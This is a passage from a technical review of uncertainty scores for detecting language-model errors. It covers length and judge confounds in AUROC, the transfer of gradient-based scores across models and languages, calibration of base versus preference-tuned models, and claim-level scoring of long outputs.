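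If a judge is more likely to mark correct answers wrong when they are long, a score that grows with length will seem to detect errors. Suppose a model gives eight answers, four with two tokens and four with ten, and half of each group are right. Every token has a negative log-likelihood of 0.2, so the totals are 0.4 for short answers and 2.0 for long ones. The total does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so its AUROC is 0.5, with ties counted as half. If the judge marks the two correct long answers wrong, six answers are labelled wrong, four of them long, and the two labelled right are both short. The AUROC rises to 0.83. Dividing the total by length gives every answer the same score and returns the AUROC to 0.5.

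Santilli and colleagues confirmed that this happens in practice, using eight uncertainty methods, seven ways of marking answers, four models of about 7 billion parameters and four question-answering datasets. Answer length alone was competitive with real uncertainty scores when answers were marked by word overlap or embedding similarity, but it ranked last when a language model marked them. Four people also marked each of 450 answers. Of the marking methods, language-model judges agreed most with people and depended least on length.

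*The Illusion of Progress* also found large shifts when the method of marking answers changed. With Mistral 7B on TriviaQA, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.843 when ROUGE marked the answers and 0.627 when a language model did. With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC rose from 0.733 to 0.789. The study's headline figure, a 45.9% drop for Mistral on another dataset, is the fall from 0.852 to 0.584 as a percentage of the lower number. As a percentage of the original AUROC, the drop is 31%.

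The two papers seem to disagree about whether length is still useful when a language model judges the answers, possibly because their prompts differed. Santilli and colleagues asked for one brief but complete sentence, which left little room for length to vary. *The Illusion of Progress* asked for concise answers, but the models often ignored the instruction, so a long reply may have been a sign that something had gone wrong.

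Neither 2026 study used word overlap to mark answers. Grünefeld and colleagues used a language model, the kind of judge that Santilli and colleagues recommend. The SemGrad paper used BEM, which Santilli and colleagues did not test, but the paper's ranking of methods hardly changed when a language model re-marked one model's answers. The judge is therefore a less likely cause of the conflict than the models and the form of their answers. The cause remains uncertain because no experiment has yet varied these factors one at a time while keeping the same gradient score.

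### Two explanations for TruthfulQA

The studies agree that TruthfulQA differs from TriviaQA, but they give different reasons. Grünefeld and colleagues emphasise popular falsehoods. A model's training data contains both the myth and the fact, and slightly different weights could favour either, so sensitivity to the weights should help detect errors. They also mention variety among the true answers, but attribute the gradient's contribution to the conflict between myth and fact. *Gradients with Respect to Semantics Preserving Embeddings* emphasises that many TruthfulQA questions have several valid answers, which should make parameter gradients misleading.

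A low AUROC does not show whether the model was confident in wrong answers or uncertain because a question had several right ones. Suppose two wrong answers score 0.7 and two right answers score 0.1, for an AUROC of 1. If the model is sure of a popular myth, one wrong answer's score might fall to 0.05. If a question has several valid answers, one right answer's score might instead rise to 0.8. Either change lowers the AUROC to 0.5.

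Both effects occur in TruthfulQA, often in the same question, as with the watermelon seeds. Comparing TruthfulQA with TriviaQA does not isolate either effect, because the datasets also differ in subject, style and typical answer form.

The results for P(True) favour the first explanation, that the models have learned misconceptions. A model that has learned a myth will also rate it as true, so P(True) should miss the error. Several valid answers should affect P(True) much less, since a model can rate each of them as true. In the SemGrad paper, P(True) fell from 0.788 on TriviaQA to 0.524 on TruthfulQA, the largest drop of any score in the table. The same models rated their own answers reasonably well on TriviaQA, so a general inability to do this does not explain the drop.

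SemGrad's results fit the second explanation better. Its AUROC was 0.12 lower on TruthfulQA than on TriviaQA, while ParaGrad's was 0.18 lower, as one would expect if having several valid answers harms parameter gradients more than semantic ones. But the AUROC of G-NLL, which uses token probabilities, fell by 0.23, more than that of either parameter-gradient score, so the results do not show a weakness peculiar to parameter gradients.

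AmbigQA consists of ambiguous questions and, unlike TruthfulQA, was not built around popular misconceptions. Li and colleagues' paraphrase score had almost the same lead over SAR on both datasets. This suggests that having several valid answers matters even without misconceptions, although the similar lead on CoQA weakens the inference.

### Uncertainty scores on ambiguous questions

In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) built two datasets of ambiguous questions, MAQA* and AmbigQA*, which give the true probabilities of each question's answers. Existing uncertainty estimators performed well on unambiguous questions but close to chance on the ambiguous ones. The paper also gives a theoretical explanation for this difference.

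A small example shows how entropy can fail. Suppose the true distribution for the Eagles question is an even split between 2017 and 2018, while the Pinckney question has one right answer, fitness. One can measure a model's error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra logarithmic penalty it pays for using its own probabilities instead of the true ones:

| Question | True split | Model's split | Entropy | Divergence from the truth |
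|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinckney | 100–0 | 99–1 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Pinckney | 100–0 | 50–50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Eagles | 50–50 | 99–1 | 0.06 | 1.61 |
| Eagles | 50–50 | 50–50 | 0.69 | 0 |

On the Pinckney question, higher entropy goes with a larger error. On the Eagles question, lower entropy does, because the lower-entropy model misses a valid answer and the higher-entropy model is exactly right. Across a mixture of such questions, entropy could be unrelated to error.

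The example also shows why results of this kind do not transfer directly to TruthfulQA. A model that puts 99% on 2017 has the wrong distribution, but 2017 is an acceptable answer, so a judge would mark it right. Scores can therefore fail to detect that a model doesn't know the full set of answers and still help somewhat in ranking individual answers, as the better scores did on TruthfulQA.

The effect of multiple answers on AUROC varies with why a question has them. *MAQA* (2024) compared questions that have one answer with questions that have several, and found that AUROC fell much more on its own world-knowledge questions than on AmbigQA. According to the paper, this is because most AmbigQA questions, although ambiguous, still call for a single answer. A model may settle on one reading of "when did the Eagles win" and be as confident as if that were the only reading, but it has to divide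 its probability among several answers when a question asks for several items.

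## Whether the best score changes with the model family

An average over three or four models can hide a score that works well in one of them and fails in another. Grünefeld and colleagues also report results for each of their four models, and the best score does change. The AUROCs below are for $p(1-p)$, which uses only the output probabilities, for the squared gradient length, for a regression that combines the two, and for P(True), the model's own rating of its answer:

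| Dataset | Model | $p(1-p)$ | Gradient | Combined | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Llama 2 7B | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| TruthfulQA | OLMo 1B | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| TruthfulQA | Phi-4 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 2 7B | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
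| TriviaQA | OLMo 1B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| TriviaQA | Phi-4 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

On TruthfulQA, $p(1-p)$ detects errors better than the gradient for both Llama models, while the gradient does better for OLMo and Phi-4. Because the two models from one family behave alike, Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that training data explains the difference. A model trained on plenty of relevant text would have little epistemic uncertainty left, so ambiguity in its output would be the main sign of error. The gradient would be more useful for a model with real gaps in its knowledge.

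Four models are weak evidence that the best score depends on the model family. Even if chance decided which of the two scores did better on each model, the result would be the same for both Llamas half the time. The gap between the scores is clear for the Llamas, at 0.10 and 0.16, but the gradient leads by only 0.02 on OLMo and 0.04 on Phi-4. The paper's correlation analysis used about 500 TruthfulQA answers from each of those last two models, and an AUROC from a sample that small has a sampling error of nearly 0.03. The four models also differ in size and architecture, and Llama 2 was compressed by a different method from the rest.

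The gradient score's small advantage with OLMo disappears on TriviaQA, and with Phi-4 the gradient score does much worse than $p(1-p)$. This counts against the idea that knowledge gaps make the gradient useful, since TriviaQA's questions mostly test recall and should show the effect. If errors on TriviaQA mostly come from memorised distortions, as Grünefeld and colleagues argue, the explanation can hold only for questions like those in TruthfulQA.

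Nor do all Llama models favour output probabilities. *Gradients with Respect to Semantics Preserving Embeddings Tell the Uncertainty* reports these AUROCs on TruthfulQA:

| Model | G-NLL | SAR | ExGrad | ParaGrad | SemGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.604 | 0.680 | 0.638 | 0.664 | 0.691 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.637 | 0.686 | 0.664 | 0.705 | 0.723 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.575 | 0.644 | 0.620 | 0.639 | 0.694 |

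All three gradient-based scores beat G-NLL in every model, and SemGrad's lead over G-NLL is largest in Llama. SemGrad comes first in every model, but its lead over SAR ranges from 0.011 in Qwen, which alone would be too small to distinguish from chance, to 0.050 in Llama. On SciQ, the best of the five scores is SAR for Qwen, ParaGrad for Mistral and SemGrad for Llama, but these changes mean little because the five scores are within 0.025 of one another in each model.

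### Gradient lengths have no common scale

Even if the same score is best in two models, its values may not be comparable between them. The isotropic estimate of an answer's variance is $\sigma^2\lVert g\rVert^2$, where $g$ is the gradient and $\sigma^2$ is the unknown weight variance. Within one model, $\sigma^2$ does not affect rankings, but it can reverse a comparison between models. For example, a model with a squared gradient length of 4 and a $\sigma^2$ of 0.01 has a variance of 0.04. A second model with a squared length of 1 and a $\sigma^2$ of 0.1 has a variance of 0.1, so it is more uncertain despite its shorter gradient.

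The length of a gradient also depends on how a model is parameterized. Suppose one model computes $p = 1/(1+e^{-wx})$ and another computes $p = 1/(1+e^{-10vx})$, with $v = w/10$. They give identical probabilities for every question $x$, but the derivative with respect to $v$ is ten times the derivative with respect to $w$, so the squared length is a hundred times as large. If both models are equally uncertain about the answer, the variance of $v$ must be a hundredth of the variance of $w$, which cancels the factor of a hundred. The isotropic score sets both variances to 1, so it makes the second model look a hundred times as uncertain.

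Grünefeld and colleagues tried to correct for scale by dividing the squared gradient length by the squared length of the weights. In the toy example, this increases the discrepancy from a factor of 100 to 10,000, because $v$ is smaller than $w$. Multiplying by the squared length instead would remove the discrepancy.

They also tested whether the relation between scores and correctness carries over to a new model. They fitted a logistic regression to marked answers from three of their models and used it to predict which of the fourth model's answers were right:

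| Model left out | TruthfulQA, gradient | TruthfulQA, gradient and $p(1-p)$ | TriviaQA, gradient | TriviaQA, gradient and $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| OLMo 1B | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Phi-4 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

The averages are between 0.44 and 0.48, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. For Phi-4 on TruthfulQA, the gradient's AUROC was 0.63 with a regression fitted to Phi-4's own answers and 0.37 with one fitted to the other three models. The two values add up to 1, as they would if the second regression had reversed the first one's ranking of Phi-4's answers.

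Grünefeld and colleagues conclude that the relation between gradient length and correctness has no consistent direction across models. Their test does not quite establish that, because the regression pooled answers from models with different score scales and accuracies. Suppose model A has one right answer with a score of 1 and three wrong answers with scores of 2, while model B has three right answers with scores of 10 and one wrong answer with a score of 20. Within each model, wrong answers score higher. But across both models, the right answers average 7.75 and the wrong ones 6.5, so a regression would associate high scores with right answers. If wrong answers also scored higher in a third model, the regression would rank every wrong answer from that model above every right one.

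Dividing by the squared length of the weights had an effect consistent with this. With the gradient as the only input, the division changed two of the eight AUROCs, from 0.53 to 0.47 and from 0.45 to 0.55. In both cases, rescaling the models only reversed the direction that the regression learned.

Something similar seems to have happened to $p(1-p)$, even though this score does not depend on the scale of the weights. Grünefeld and colleagues attribute the 0.61 for Phi-4 to it and argue that it transfers because it uses only output probabilities. But the combined results on TriviaQA for the other three models (0.38, 0.35 and 0.44) are nearly what $p(1-p)$ alone would give with its direction reversed (0.39, 0.36 and 0.45). Pooling models that differ in accuracy and in their typical probabilities could also cause such a reversal. Replacing each score with its rank among the same model's answers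 before pooling could avoid the problem, and it requires no marked answers from the new model.

Grad Detect, the classifier trained on gradient directions, performed about equally well in all four model families tested. It was trained separately for each model, using marked answers, so its results do not show that a detector trained on one model would work on another.

### Detectors that change with the language

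A detector may not transfer even when its scores are put on a common scale. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) tested transfer across languages instead of models. For each of six models, they trained a small network to tell wrong answers from right ones, using the model's token probabilities and measures of how its hidden states and attention patterns changed from layer to layer. The models answered 772 TruthfulQA questions in English and in Arabic translation. GPT-4o marked the answers, and its marks agreed with a human annotator's on 91% of a sample of 180 answers, some of them from a separate Arabic dataset.

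| Model | English to English | Arabic to Arabic | English to Arabic | Arabic to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| SILMA 9B | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Aya 23 8B | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.57 |

The training language comes first in each heading, and the figures are AUROCs. Phi-4-mini's detector performed almost as well when the language changed, while SILMA's fell below 0.5 in both directions. Differences in feature scale between the languages are an unlikely cause, because Alansari and colleagues had transformed each language's features separately to follow the same bell-shaped distribution. With 193 test answers, the sampling error is about 0.04, so SILMA's detector may be performing at chance rather than ranking answers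 in reverse.

Alansari and colleagues attribute the differences to training data. ALLaM and SILMA concentrate on Arabic, and models trained on a more balanced mix of languages may represent English and Arabic in more similar ways. Aya only partly fits this explanation. It is multilingual, yet its Arabic detector reached only 0.57 on English answers, compared with 0.83 for its English detector.

The most useful features also varied between models. When the network used one group of features at a time on the English questions, hidden states gave the highest AUROC for ALLaM and Aya, attention for SILMA, Phi-4-mini and Qwen2.5, and token probabilities for Ministral. Many of the gaps were small, but for Qwen2.5 attention reached an AUROC of about 0.70 and token probabilities only 0.55.

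One of the probability features in *CrossHallu*, the "mean probability gradient", is the average size of the change in the highest token probability from one position in the answer to the next. If the highest probabilities at three positions are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the changes are 0.4 and 0.3, and the feature is 0.35. Despite its name, the feature is not a derivative of the answer's likelihood and needs no backward pass. *CrossHallu* therefore provides evidence that internal signals depend on the model, but no evidence about parameter gradients or semantic gradients.

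### Where to take a semantic gradient

A semantic gradient has to be taken at the right place in the input, and that place depends on the model's chat template, the formatting that separates the user's text from the reply. The marker that works best for Llama 3.1 8B opens the label naming the next speaker, while the best one for Qwen3 4B opens a new turn. For Mistral Nemo, the best position is not a template marker. A position found for one model may not exist in another. Base models usually have no chat template, and *Gradients with Respect to Semantics Preserving Embeddings Tell the Uncertainty* tested only instruction-tuned models.

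The depth of the useful layers seems to vary less between models. SemGrad uses the deeper half of the layers in all three models. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) found something similar with classifiers that predict semantic entropy from a model's hidden states. The useful hidden states came from the middle and later layers across models and tasks.

Semantic gradients also depend on the scale of a model's hidden states. Because SemGrad is an average, longer hidden states do not automatically raise the score, but averaging does not correct for the size of the numbers in them. If one model's hidden states were ten times as large as another's and its later layers compensated exactly, both models would give the same probabilities, but the first model's SemGrad score would be a tenth of the second's, so a threshold set for one would be wrong for the other.

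### Calibration before and after tuning

Probabilities have a natural scale, so a threshold based on them could in principle work for any calibrated model. Nakkiran and colleagues studied when models are calibrated about the meaning of their answers. They gave each model five worked examples, sampled 50 answers to every question at a temperature of 1 and grouped the answers by meaning. The model's semantic confidence is the share of samples in the largest group, so it is 0.7 if 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris. A model is semantically calibrated if its confidence matches how often its most common answer is right. For example, that answer should be right on about 70% of the questions where the model's confidence is 0.7.

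The theory predicts that a model will be calibrated if it was trained with the logarithmic penalty on the next token and can predict from the question alone how its answers will be distributed over meanings. This doesn't require the right answer, because the model only has to predict its own behaviour.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations of base and instruction-tuned models from several families, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen. The questions came from TriviaQA, SimpleQA (a harder set of factual questions) and two sets of math problems, GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2. Each model answered in a word or phrase, in a sentence, or after reasoning step by step. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated, even those with a billion parameters or fewer, and their calibration error was unrelated to their accuracy. The miscalibrated instruction-tuned models were mostly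 overconfident.

A comparison within one family suggests that preference training is the part of tuning that harms calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base version of Mistral 7B, a version trained further to imitate example conversations, and a version that also went through direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the answers that people or other models prefer. The imitation-trained version, which was tuned with the same logarithmic penalty as in the original training, remained fairly well calibrated, while the preference-trained version was significantly miscalibrated. The comparison covers only one lineage, but it shows that two models from the same family can need different thresholds.

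Base models were calibrated on the math problems when they had to answer at once, but underconfident when they reasoned step by step. Their most common answer was almost always right, although many of the samples disagreed with it. If 30 of 50 solutions reach the same answer, the confidence is 0.6, and a rule that withholds every answer below 0.7 would reject one that is very probably correct. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned first were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2, so no single correction would work for both datasets.

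The theory also provides a check on calibration that needs no marked answers. Nakkiran and colleagues added a small set of trainable weights to base Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and trained them to predict the distribution of the model's own final answers from a GSM8K question alone. The better these predictions were, the lower the model's calibration error. The prediction is hard when the model reasons step by step, because the added weights have to predict the result of a calculation the model has not yet done.

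These results concern calibration rather than ranking, and they measure confidence by the agreement among 50 samples rather than the likelihood of one greedy answer. Even so, they show an advantage of semantic confidence over gradient length, which is that its values can be interpreted before anyone marks an answer. In a calibrated base model, about 70% of answers with a confidence of 0.7 are correct.

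### Setting up a score for a new model

Someone who wants to use a gradient-based score with a new model has to repeat several steps:

1. **Choose the token position and layers.** For a semantic gradient, recompute the Semantic Preservation Score, which needs paraphrased questions but no marked answers.
2. **Mark a sample of the model's own answers.** The prompt, the language and the style of answer should match the intended use. So should the standard of correctness, such as exact match or equivalence of meaning.
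3. **Check the sign.** Compute the AUROC directly from the scores, without fitting a regression first. If it is clearly below 0.5, reverse the score for this model.
4. **Set the threshold.** Choose the value that gives an acceptable error rate among the answers that remain, then confirm it on marked answers that played no part in the choice.

The third step requires more answers if the score is weak. For example, if the true AUROC is 0.6, the value measured on 20 right and 20 wrong answers would fall below 0.5 about one time in seven, suggesting the wrong sign. With 100 of each, this would happen less than 1% of the time.

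A high AUROC on the marked sample can also mislead if the sample mixes kinds of question. *Semantic Entropy Probes* points out that for a fairly inaccurate model, such as Llama 2 7B, merely recognising yes-or-no questions can give a high AUROC. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 yes-or-no questions right but only 10 of 100 open ones. A score of 0 for every yes-or-no question and 1 for every open one would have an AUROC of 0.74 without using any information about the individual answers. Computing the AUROC separately for each kind of question would reveal this, because both values would be 0.5.

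## Tasks other than short question answering

Longer outputs change both what counts as an error and which uncertainty scores detect it. For example, a translation can be mostly right, and a biography can contain one false date among thirty true facts. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) compared about thirty scores on several kinds of task.

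### Translation and summarisation

The benchmark tests base versions of Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B on seven datasets. TriviaQA, CoQA, the multiple-choice exam MMLU and the school math set GSM8K contain questions. The other three are XSum, for one-sentence summaries of news articles, and two sets for translation into English, one from French and one from German. A further task, fact-checking biographies, uses other models and covers four languages.

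Vashurin and colleagues use the prediction–rejection ratio, where 0 is chance level and 1 is the best possible score. The ratio works with graded measures of quality, so it doesn't require a cutoff between correct and wrong translations. They scored translations with COMET, a model trained to estimate translation quality, and AlignScore, a model that measures how well the output agrees with a reference text.

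These are averages over the two models, and over both language pairs for translation:

| Score | GSM8K, accuracy | Translation, COMET | Translation, AlignScore | Summaries, AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| Perplexity | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.10 | −0.07 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.12 | −0.37 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
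| SAR | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Degree matrix | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

The degree-matrix score, which comes from Lin and colleagues, needs only the text of $K$ sampled outputs. It is one minus their average similarity:

$$U_{\text{Deg}} = 1 - \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i,j} s_{ij}$$

If two of three samples agree completely and the third agrees with neither, the nine similarities add up to 5 and the score is 0.44.

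On translation, the ranking of methods depends on the quality measure. With COMET, mean token entropy did about as well as SAR and better than semantic entropy, although it needs no extra samples. With AlignScore, the degree matrix did almost twice as well as any other method in the table, on the same translations. Part of that lead may arise because the degree matrix uses a language model to judge whether one sample follows from another, and AlignScore makes much the same kind of judgement about the output and the reference. If both models miss the same kinds of error, the degree matrix will look better than it is.

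Summarisation is the only task on which the token-based scores failed altogether. The ratio for mean token entropy was −0.41 with Stable LM and −0.33 with Mistral, so the models' more confident summaries tended to be worse. However, the average AlignScores were only 0.03 and 0.07 out of 1, so the test mostly compares bad summaries with slightly better ones. A base model without worked examples can produce repetitive or irrelevant text with high confidence, which may explain the negative ratios. The ratio also depends on how quality is measured. For Stable LM, a score that also accounts for how likely the text would be without the prompt had a ratio of 0.61 with word overlap as the quality measure and 0.04 with AlignScore.

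Vashurin and colleagues also grouped the outputs of all seven datasets by length. For outputs of one or two characters, the ratio was 0.71 for negative log-likelihood and 0.64 for the degree matrix. For outputs of more than 210 characters, the ratios were 0.26 and 0.63. They recommend token-based scores for short outputs and sample-based scores for long ones. This comparison mixes the effect of length with the effect of task, because the shortest outputs must be mostly multiple-choice letters and the longest come from other tasks. On GSM8K, where solutions are long, the degree matrix did worse than negative log-likelihood.

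### Scoring long answers claim by claim

A single score for a long factual answer is of little use if nearly every answer contains a mistake. In the biography task, Mistral 7B wrote biographies of 100 famous people containing 2,499 claims, of which 20.5% were unsupported. If errors occurred independently at that rate, only about one biography in 300 would be free of them. Labelling whole biographies right or wrong would therefore leave almost no right ones to compare with the wrong ones. A single score also wouldn't show a reader which of a biography's 25 or so claims to check.

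Vashurin and colleagues therefore score each claim separately:

1. The model writes a biography of up to 256 tokens.
2. GPT-4 splits it into short claims and identifies the tokens that express each one.
3. A program computes the uncertainty score from those tokens alone.
4. GPT-4 marks each claim as supported or unsupported, and the program discards those it cannot decide.
5. The AUROC compares the scores of unsupported and supported claims.

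GPT-4's marks agreed with human marks on 98% of 97 sampled English claims and on 89% of those sampled in Arabic, Russian and Chinese.

Picking out a claim's tokens does not remove the uncertainty about what to say next. Suppose a model writes "Marie Curie was born in" and gives 0.6 to "Warsaw", 0.3 to "1867" and 0.1 to "1868". If it writes "1867", the low probability mainly reflects the choice between giving a place and giving a year. Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) removes this choice from the calculation. At each position $j$, a separate language model compares the claim with versions that contain the other likely tokens. It sorts the tokens into those that preserve the claim's meaning, $E_j$, those that contradict it, $C_j$, and those that do neither:

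$$\text{CCP}_j = \frac{\sum_{k\in E_j} p_{jk}}{\sum_{k\in E_j\cup C_j} p_{jk}}, \qquad U_{\text{claim}} = 1 - \prod_j \text{CCP}_j$$

Here $p_{jk}$ is the probability of token $k$ at position $j$. "Warsaw" neither supports nor contradicts the year, so it is excluded from the calculation, and the value for "1867" is $0.3/(0.3+0.1) = 0.75$.

On Mistral's English biographies, CCP had an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.65 for negative log-likelihood, 0.64 for maximum token entropy, and 0.62 for both perplexity and P(True). CCP also had the highest AUROC with the other English model and in Arabic and Russian, but in Chinese it tied with P(True) at 0.61. Like other probability scores, CCP misses errors that the model makes with near certainty.

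Sampling is harder to use on individual claims, since a second biography may not mention the same fact. A program can still check whether each sampled answer supports the claim. Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, build a graph that links every claim to the sampled answers that support it. The simplest score is the number of links a claim has, so a claim supported by nine of ten answers is rated more reliable than one supported by two. Other scores, such as PageRank, also depend on how well connected those answers are.

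Chauhan and colleagues tested four commercial models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on 500 questions about rivers and 84 about edible mushrooms. Each answer contained about 32 claims. Classifiers trained on labelled claims to combine several scores beat the best single score for every model on both topics, but detection was still only moderate. On the river questions, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, had an AUROC of 0.713 for GPT-4o and 0.686 for GPT-4o mini.

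### Agreement between programs and between solutions

Two programs can share almost no text and still do the same thing, as when one adds up a list of numbers with a loop and another calls a built-in function. Measures of textual similarity would treat these programs as disagreeing. Chauhan and colleagues instead asked a language model whether two programs would give identical outputs for all valid inputs, grouped the programs accordingly, and computed an entropy over the groups, much as semantic entropy does with answers grouped by meaning.

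One study used 1,052 Python problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming tasks, and marked a program right if it passed the test cases. The best single score for each model had an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.87, and combining scores raised this by only 0.01 or 0.02. Length alone therefore does not make errors hard to detect. Code may be easier to score than a long factual answer because a program passes or fails as a whole, and running it is a more reliable check than comparing a claim with an encyclopedia.

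Token probabilities were more useful for some commercial models than for others. On the OpenR1-Math set of math questions, the best score from a single answer's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.806 for GPT-4o, against 0.783 for the best score that used only text. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 0.617 and 0.832. The four models come from only two companies, but they differed enough that it is risky to choose a score without testing it on the model it will be used with.

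*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also found that agreement between samples worked well. It tested 21 scores on TriviaQA, GSM8K and HumanEval (Python programming problems), using models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families. The models either answered immediately or reasoned first. The degree-matrix score and a
closely related score, EigV, performed best overall. EigV is a continuous count of the distinct meanings among the samples. It equals 2 if the samples form two groups with complete agreement within each group and none between them.

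Ou and colleagues found that the effectiveness of scores depended on the task and on whether the model reasoned first, which the overall result does not show. The overall result also contrasts with the degree matrix's weak result on GSM8K in LM-Polygraph, possibly because LM-Polygraph compared whole solutions, which can differ in their steps and wording even when they reach the same number.

Ou and colleagues also report that larger models had lower uncertainty scores, which they describe as a scaling law. The scores could be lower because larger models make fewer errors, because they are more overconfident, or both, so lower scores do not imply better error detection.

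### The shape of the entropy sequence

A worked solution may contain hundreds of tokens, so its mean entropy could hide a brief period in which the model was very unsure. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *EDIS*, argue that changes in entropy during the solution reveal more than the average does. Their Entropy Dynamics Instability Score counts two patterns in the token entropies $H_1, \ldots, H_T$:

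$$S_{\text{burst}} = \#\{t : H_{t+w} - H_t > 1.36\}$$

$$S_{\text{rebound}} = \#\{t : H_t - \min_{s<t} H_s > 1.33\}$$

A burst is a large rise over $w$ tokens. A rebound is a position where the entropy is far above its lowest earlier value, which suggests that the model has lost confidence it once had. The score multiplies the average of the two counts by a factor that grows with the variance of the entropies:

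$$\text{EDIS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(S_{\text{burst}} + S_{\text{rebound}})\,(1 + \operatorname{Var}(H))$$

For example, if the token entropies are 0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 1.7, 0.1 and 1.8, and $w$ is 2, the only burst is the rise from 0.1 at the second token to 1.7 at the fourth. There are two rebounds, because the fourth and sixth tokens are both more than 1.33 above the earlier minimum of 0.1. The variance is 0.53 and the score is $1.5 \times 1.53 = 2.29$. Six entropies of 0.8 have the same mean but a score of 0.

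Zhu and colleagues tested EDIS on 26,356 solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small base model for mathematics. The problems came from four collections, ranging from GSM8K to the AIME competition. EDIS had an AUROC of 0.804, compared with 0.673 for mean entropy. Of the 10% of solutions with the lowest EDIS scores, 91.1% were right, compared with 61.0% of the 10% with the lowest mean entropy.

They also used EDIS to choose among solutions to the same problem, keeping the eight with the lowest scores out of 128. This raised the small model's average accuracy from 29.9%, when it wrote only eight solutions, to 54.5%. Accuracy rose from 40.9% to 61.9% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but only from 58.8% to 62.2% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

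The results are strong for the two base models, but they may depend less on the shape of the sequence than the name suggests. Once the entropy has dropped close to zero, as it usually does early in a solution, the running minimum stays there. From then on, every token with an entropy above about 1.33 counts as a rebound, even without a recent dip, so half of the spike count is just the number of high-entropy tokens.

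That number grows with length. Writing the example sequence twice in a row doubles EDIS to 4.58 and leaves the mean entropy unchanged. If wrong solutions tend to be longer, EDIS would rank them as more uncertain even if their entropies behaved no differently. Pooling the four collections may add to this effect, because the model gets more of the harder problems wrong and those problems probably need longer solutions. Choosing among solutions to one problem removes differences between problems but not differences in length. Zhu and colleagues do not compare solutions of equal length.

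Some of the improvement may also come from discarding garbled text. In the wrong solution that the paper shows token by token, high entropy is concentrated around fragments such as "cheduler" and stray Thai characters. Garbled text is worth detecting, but it is different from the plausible mistakes that readers find hard to spot.

### Separating uncertainty from length

Reasoning models write out long reasoning before their final answer. This reasoning may already settle the answer, so the answer's tokens can have high probabilities even if the reasoning was wrong. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) therefore computes its score from the reasoning and leaves out the final answer's tokens.

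The score combines the mean token entropy of the reasoning with a measurement of the model's hidden state. Braun and colleagues start from published lists of words that express uncertainty, such as "ambiguous" and "contradictory", or certainty, such as "unquestionably". They sort these into four categories: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. For each category they find a direction in the hidden states that leads the model toward the words expressing uncertainty and away from those expressing certainty.

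Finding the directions requires a Jacobian, a table of derivatives showing how changes in the hidden states of a middle layer affect those of the final layer. Averaging it over generic text gives one fixed table per model, which converts a word's vector in the output matrix into a direction in the middle layer. Unlike gradient-based scoring, this method needs no backward pass for a new answer, because the table does not depend on the answer.

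The program then measures how closely the hidden state at the end of the reasoning aligns with the four directions. The alignment value is 2.63 if the state points equally toward all four and 0.63 if it points equally away from them. The final score, called U-Lens, is the alignment value multiplied by the mean entropy.

Braun and colleagues tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and Magistral Small on TriviaQA, olympiad mathematics and two multiple-choice collections covering many subjects. To control for length, they divided each model's outputs on each dataset into ten groups by token count, computed the AUROC within each group and averaged the results. These are averages over the three models:

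| Score | Ordinary AUROC | AUROC at similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 0.686 | 0.524 |
| Mean negative log-likelihood | 0.669 | 0.653 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.673 | 0.659 |
| Maximum token entropy | 0.677 | 0.626 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.678 | 0.660 |
| P(True) | 0.567 | 0.556 |
| TokUR | 0.696 | 0.602 |
| U-Lens | 0.711 | 0.692 |

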